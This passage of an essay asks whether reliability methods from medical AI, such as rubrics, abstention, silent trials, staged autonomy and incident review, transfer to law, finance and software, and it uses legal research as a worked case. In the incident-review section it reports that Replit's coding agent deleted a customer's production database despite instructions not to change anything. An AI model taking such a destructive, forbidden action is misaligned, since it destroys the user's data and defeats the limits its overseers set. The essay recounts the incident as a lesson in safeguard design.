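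Waymo then removes human supervision in stages. According to Waymo, in July 2026 it was testing a new vehicle with a specialist on board and preparing to carry employees in driverless cars in four new cities. By the end of August, anyone in Dallas or Houston could hail a driverless car.

Abridge's scribe has no comparable public record, even though the company has processed more than 100 million doctor visits. One reason is that a crash is much easier to notice than a symptom missing from a visit note. Another is that the law requires driverless car companies to report crashes. They don't have to report their mileage, though, and only Waymo does so voluntarily, so the IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any of Waymo's competitors. The researchers also had to judge crash reports by hand, which *Rise of the machines*, the study's abstract, calls unsustainable as fleets grow.

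Healthcare also borrows methods from other sectors. On Latent Space, Abridge engineer Asawa compared the company's gradual releases to the rollout of self-driving cars, saying that early real-world use helps Abridge build realistic test cases. The comparison shows that Asawa saw driverless cars as the model to follow, though it doesn't prove that Abridge copied Waymo.

Healthcare has a better claim to be first in two respects. The FDA authorised the autonomous eye test in 2018, two years before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix. Medical researchers have also tested AI in randomised trials, such as MASAI and the Penda study in Nairobi. In a large trial, random assignment means the groups being compared are likely to be similar, whereas Waymo has to adjust its figures for differences between its cars' journeys and those of human drivers. However, medicine developed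 randomised trials to test drugs and other treatments long before AI developers needed them.

### Error budgets that ignore wrong answers

Large consumer software companies have strict reliability targets of a different kind. Google popularised the error budget, the amount of failure a service's target permits. A service that must work 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. A team that uses up its budget stops releasing new features until the service is reliable again, which gives engineers a strong reason to prevent outages.

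Error budgets usually count failed responses, not false answers. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests, fails to reply to one and gives wrong answers to 100. It meets a 99.9% target, because the budget counts only the request that got no reply.

Anthropic described a failure of this kind in September 2025. Three faults in its infrastructure had made some of Claude's answers worse over several weeks. One sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Claude was still responding, and the company's regular evaluations did not pick up the decline that users were reporting.

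A hospital could set an error budget for wrong answers too. It might allow five serious errors per 100,000 notes and freeze software updates whenever the rate went higher. But the budget would work only if the hospital could measure that rate, which is harder than measuring server failures. Software can check automatically whether a server replied, while finding a serious error in a note takes a clinician or a fallible automated judge.

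### What each method needs in order to transfer

Six methods from earlier in the argument could be useful outside medicine, but each depends on conditions that some sectors lack.

| Method | What it needs | Law | Finance | Software engineering | Public services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written rubrics | Experts who agree | On citations, less on strategy | On calculations, less on forecasts | Yes, and tests can often replace them | On clear rules, less on discretion |
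| Worst-case scoring | Repeatable tasks and a grader that spots grave errors | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Partly |
| Abstention | Someone able to take the difficult cases | In firms, but not for people without a lawyer | Usually | Usually | Often not, because of backlogs |
| Silent trials | Correct answers that arrive in time | Slow if they depend on a verdict | Quick for some fraud, slow for loans | Often quick | Slow, and often only after an appeal |
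| Staged autonomy | Errors that show up before the next stage, and a way to undo them | Before filing | Before money moves | Mostly, except for lost data | Only if payments continue during a dispute |
| Incident review | People who report errors and can examine the evidence | Limited by client confidentiality | Strong in regulated firms | Common | Varies widely |

**Expert-written rubrics** are already used outside medicine. In November 2025 Scale AI released PRBench, which has 1,100 tasks in law and finance and more than 19,000 criteria written by professionals. Its format resembles HealthBench's and may have carried over from healthcare, although the legal AI company Harvey had introduced a benchmark with lawyer-written scoring criteria in August 2024, nine months before HealthBench. Legal rubrics probably share the weakness that Farrow's team found in medical ones. For example, a criterion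 that checks whether a memo mentions the filing deadline may miss a wrong date.

**Worst-case scoring** also appeared outside healthcare first. When the software company Sierra published τ-bench in June 2024, it reported how often an agent succeeded every time it repeated the same customer service task. GPT-4o succeeded on all eight attempts for fewer than 25% of the retail tasks. A follow-up in 2025 extended the test to telecoms. The method suits any task that a developer can reset and run again, but a dangerous answer still gets a good score if the grader misses the danger.

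**Abstention** is older still. In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to guess. Waymo's cars now do something similar when they request information from a remote worker about an unusual situation. Public services often have nobody free to give such help. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, compared welfare payments with averaged annual income and sent people debt notices when the two didn't match. Caseworkers had previously investigated such discrepancies, but Robodebt left people to prove that they owed nothing. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice instead of declining to answer.

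Silent trials have a counterpart in lending. Banks have long run a "challenger" model alongside the one they use for decisions to compare the two. They find out which borrowers repaid, but not whether the people they rejected would have done so. Hospitals have the same problem with X-rays that software clears and nobody reads. Software teams can often learn sooner whether a change works, because they can run it against existing tests before it affects users.

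**Staged autonomy** works best when people can reverse mistakes. In December 2025 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority named the first firms, including NatWest and Monzo, that would test AI in live conditions with its support. A bank can limit an agent to small payments at first, much as Utah began by having physicians review every prescription renewal. But the agent's record on small payments would provide little evidence of how it would handle a large transfer that a fraudster had disguised.

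**Incident review** is already common in software, where companies publish reports such as Anthropic's. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database despite instructions not to change anything. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which protects live data even if the agent ignores its instructions. The British Post Office, by contrast, insisted for years that its Horizon accounting software was reliable, and prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over shortfalls that the software had helped to create.

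None of these examples shows a method that only healthcare could have produced. They support premise 4, because similar methods work in different sectors, but they weaken premise 3, because several of those sectors developed their methods before healthcare did or independently of it.

### Fraudsters, hackers and other adversaries

All six methods work less well if someone is trying to cause errors. An error rate measured on ordinary cases shows how often the system will fail by accident. A bank may accept a lending system that wrongly approves 1 fraudulent application in 10,000, but a criminal who finds the one that works can submit it 1,000 times under different names.

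Safety engineers often treat deliberate attacks as a separate problem. The FAA's definition of external events covers lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage, which other rules address. Rabanser and colleagues likewise exclude deliberate attacks from their measures of reliability. Medicine has some adversaries, such as people who invent symptoms to obtain opioids, but most patients want the doctor to get the diagnosis right. Finance and software face attackers every day. If a bank copied a hospital's silent trial, in which the system runs without making decisions, it would also need people to attack the system, because criminals would have no reason to reveal their methods during the trial.

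### Legal research as a test case

Lessons from healthcare seem likely to carry over to a law firm that wants AI to find court decisions supporting an argument. Like doctors, lawyers are licensed, can be sued for malpractice and have a duty to check what they sign. The task also resembles clinical decision support because the system has to search a large literature and apply it to one person's circumstances.

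AI's record in legal work so far is poor. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited six decisions ChatGPT had invented. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court cases worldwide involving AI-generated falsehoods, many of them from people representing themselves. In a study published in 2025, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found false information in 17% to 33% of answers from specialist legal tools made by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They ran the tests in 2024, so current products may do better.

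The firm should first separate the types of error. An invented decision is easy to detect because software can look up every citation, the legal equivalent of the automatic allergy check. If a brief has 20 citations and each has a 1% chance of being invented, about 18% of briefs will contain at least one fake (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). A lookup that catches 99% of the fakes cuts that to about 0.2%.

A real decision that does not support the argument will pass the lookup. If 2% of citations have this problem, about a third of briefs will contain at least one. Someone has to read the cited passages, which takes two hours at six minutes each. The firm still saves time if the AI has replaced five hours of searching. In Almeida's breast cancer study, the oncologist also found fewer invented references than real ones that did not support the claim, so this part of the medical experience seems relevant.

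Omissions are the hardest errors to find. A lawyer who relies on the AI may never learn of a decision that would lose the case. In the US, failing to tell the court about a binding decision that directly contradicts the argument can also be professional misconduct. The firm can look for omissions with something like a silent trial, in which it runs the system on 200 closed cases and compares the results with what its lawyers found. Even if the AI finds every decisive precedent, it could still miss one in up to 1.5% of similar cases, by the rule of three. The lawyers may have missed some too, so a specialist should review any decision that only the AI found.

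Rubrics would help with this comparison if the firm limits them to questions on which lawyers agree, such as whether a decision is still valid. They would be much less useful for deciding which argument will persuade a judge. The firm also should not wait for verdicts to score the system, because a verdict may take years and a client can lose despite excellent research.

The firm could expand the system's role in stages, first using it to supplement a lawyer's search, then to write a first draft. It should not let the system file documents, because the court will hold the lawyer responsible and may rely on an error before anyone withdraws it. Abstention is straightforward at a firm because the system can pass uncertain questions to a lawyer. If the system abstained for someone without a lawyer, that person would have nobody to ask.

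In litigation, the opposing side has a strong reason to check every citation and tell the judge about any mistake. Medicine lacks this safeguard, because nobody earns money by finding errors in a patient's notes. Contracts and private legal advice lack it too, so an error there may stay hidden until the parties have a dispute. A firm that measured its error rate only from judges' complaints would miss those errors.

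### Whether medical lessons apply to any enterprise

The Gradient Flow newsletter's *AI Reliability Patterns That Generalize Beyond Medicine* argues that the principles "apply directly to any enterprise AI application", a much broader claim than this example supports. It recommends that companies base answers on trusted sources, have systems decline to answer when uncertain, and design workflows around human review. It names financial analysis, legal documents and software engineering as suitable fields.

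That is reasonable as general advice, since language models invent facts in every field and people can trust them too much in any office. But some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The newsletter describes a medical AI that recommended growth hormone when told to act as a physician and refused it when told to act as an insurance representative. It calls this non-deterministic behaviour, but the system had received different instructions. A company that followed this diagnosis might test a system by running the same prompt repeatedly, which would not reveal the problem.

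Lessons do not always transfer even within one medical specialty. Gradient Flow cites a mammography trial in which radiologists found 50% of cancers with AI and 68% without it. In the MASAI trial, screening with AI found more cancers than standard screening did. The difference may lie in the software, the cases or the way radiologists used it. Since results can vary this much within mammography, a bank can't assume that a hospital's workflow will suit its loan officers.

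Others argue the opposite, that healthcare's safeguards depend on licensing, liability and a professional culture that other sectors lack. They are partly right, since abstention is pointless without a competent person to take over, and incident review fails if people hide their mistakes. Yet lawyers are licensed, can lose malpractice suits and have a professional duty to check their work, and some still submitted invented court decisions. Software engineers usually need no licence, but they use version control and automated tests, and often publish accounts of what went wrong.

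The surgical checklist, which owes much to aviation, shows why both views need qualifying. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when staff adopted the World Health Organization's checklist. Ontario then told its hospitals to use surgical checklists. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues reported that the death rate at 101 of those hospitals had gone from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the hospitals said they were using the checklist, but the researchers could not tell how carefully staff went through it.
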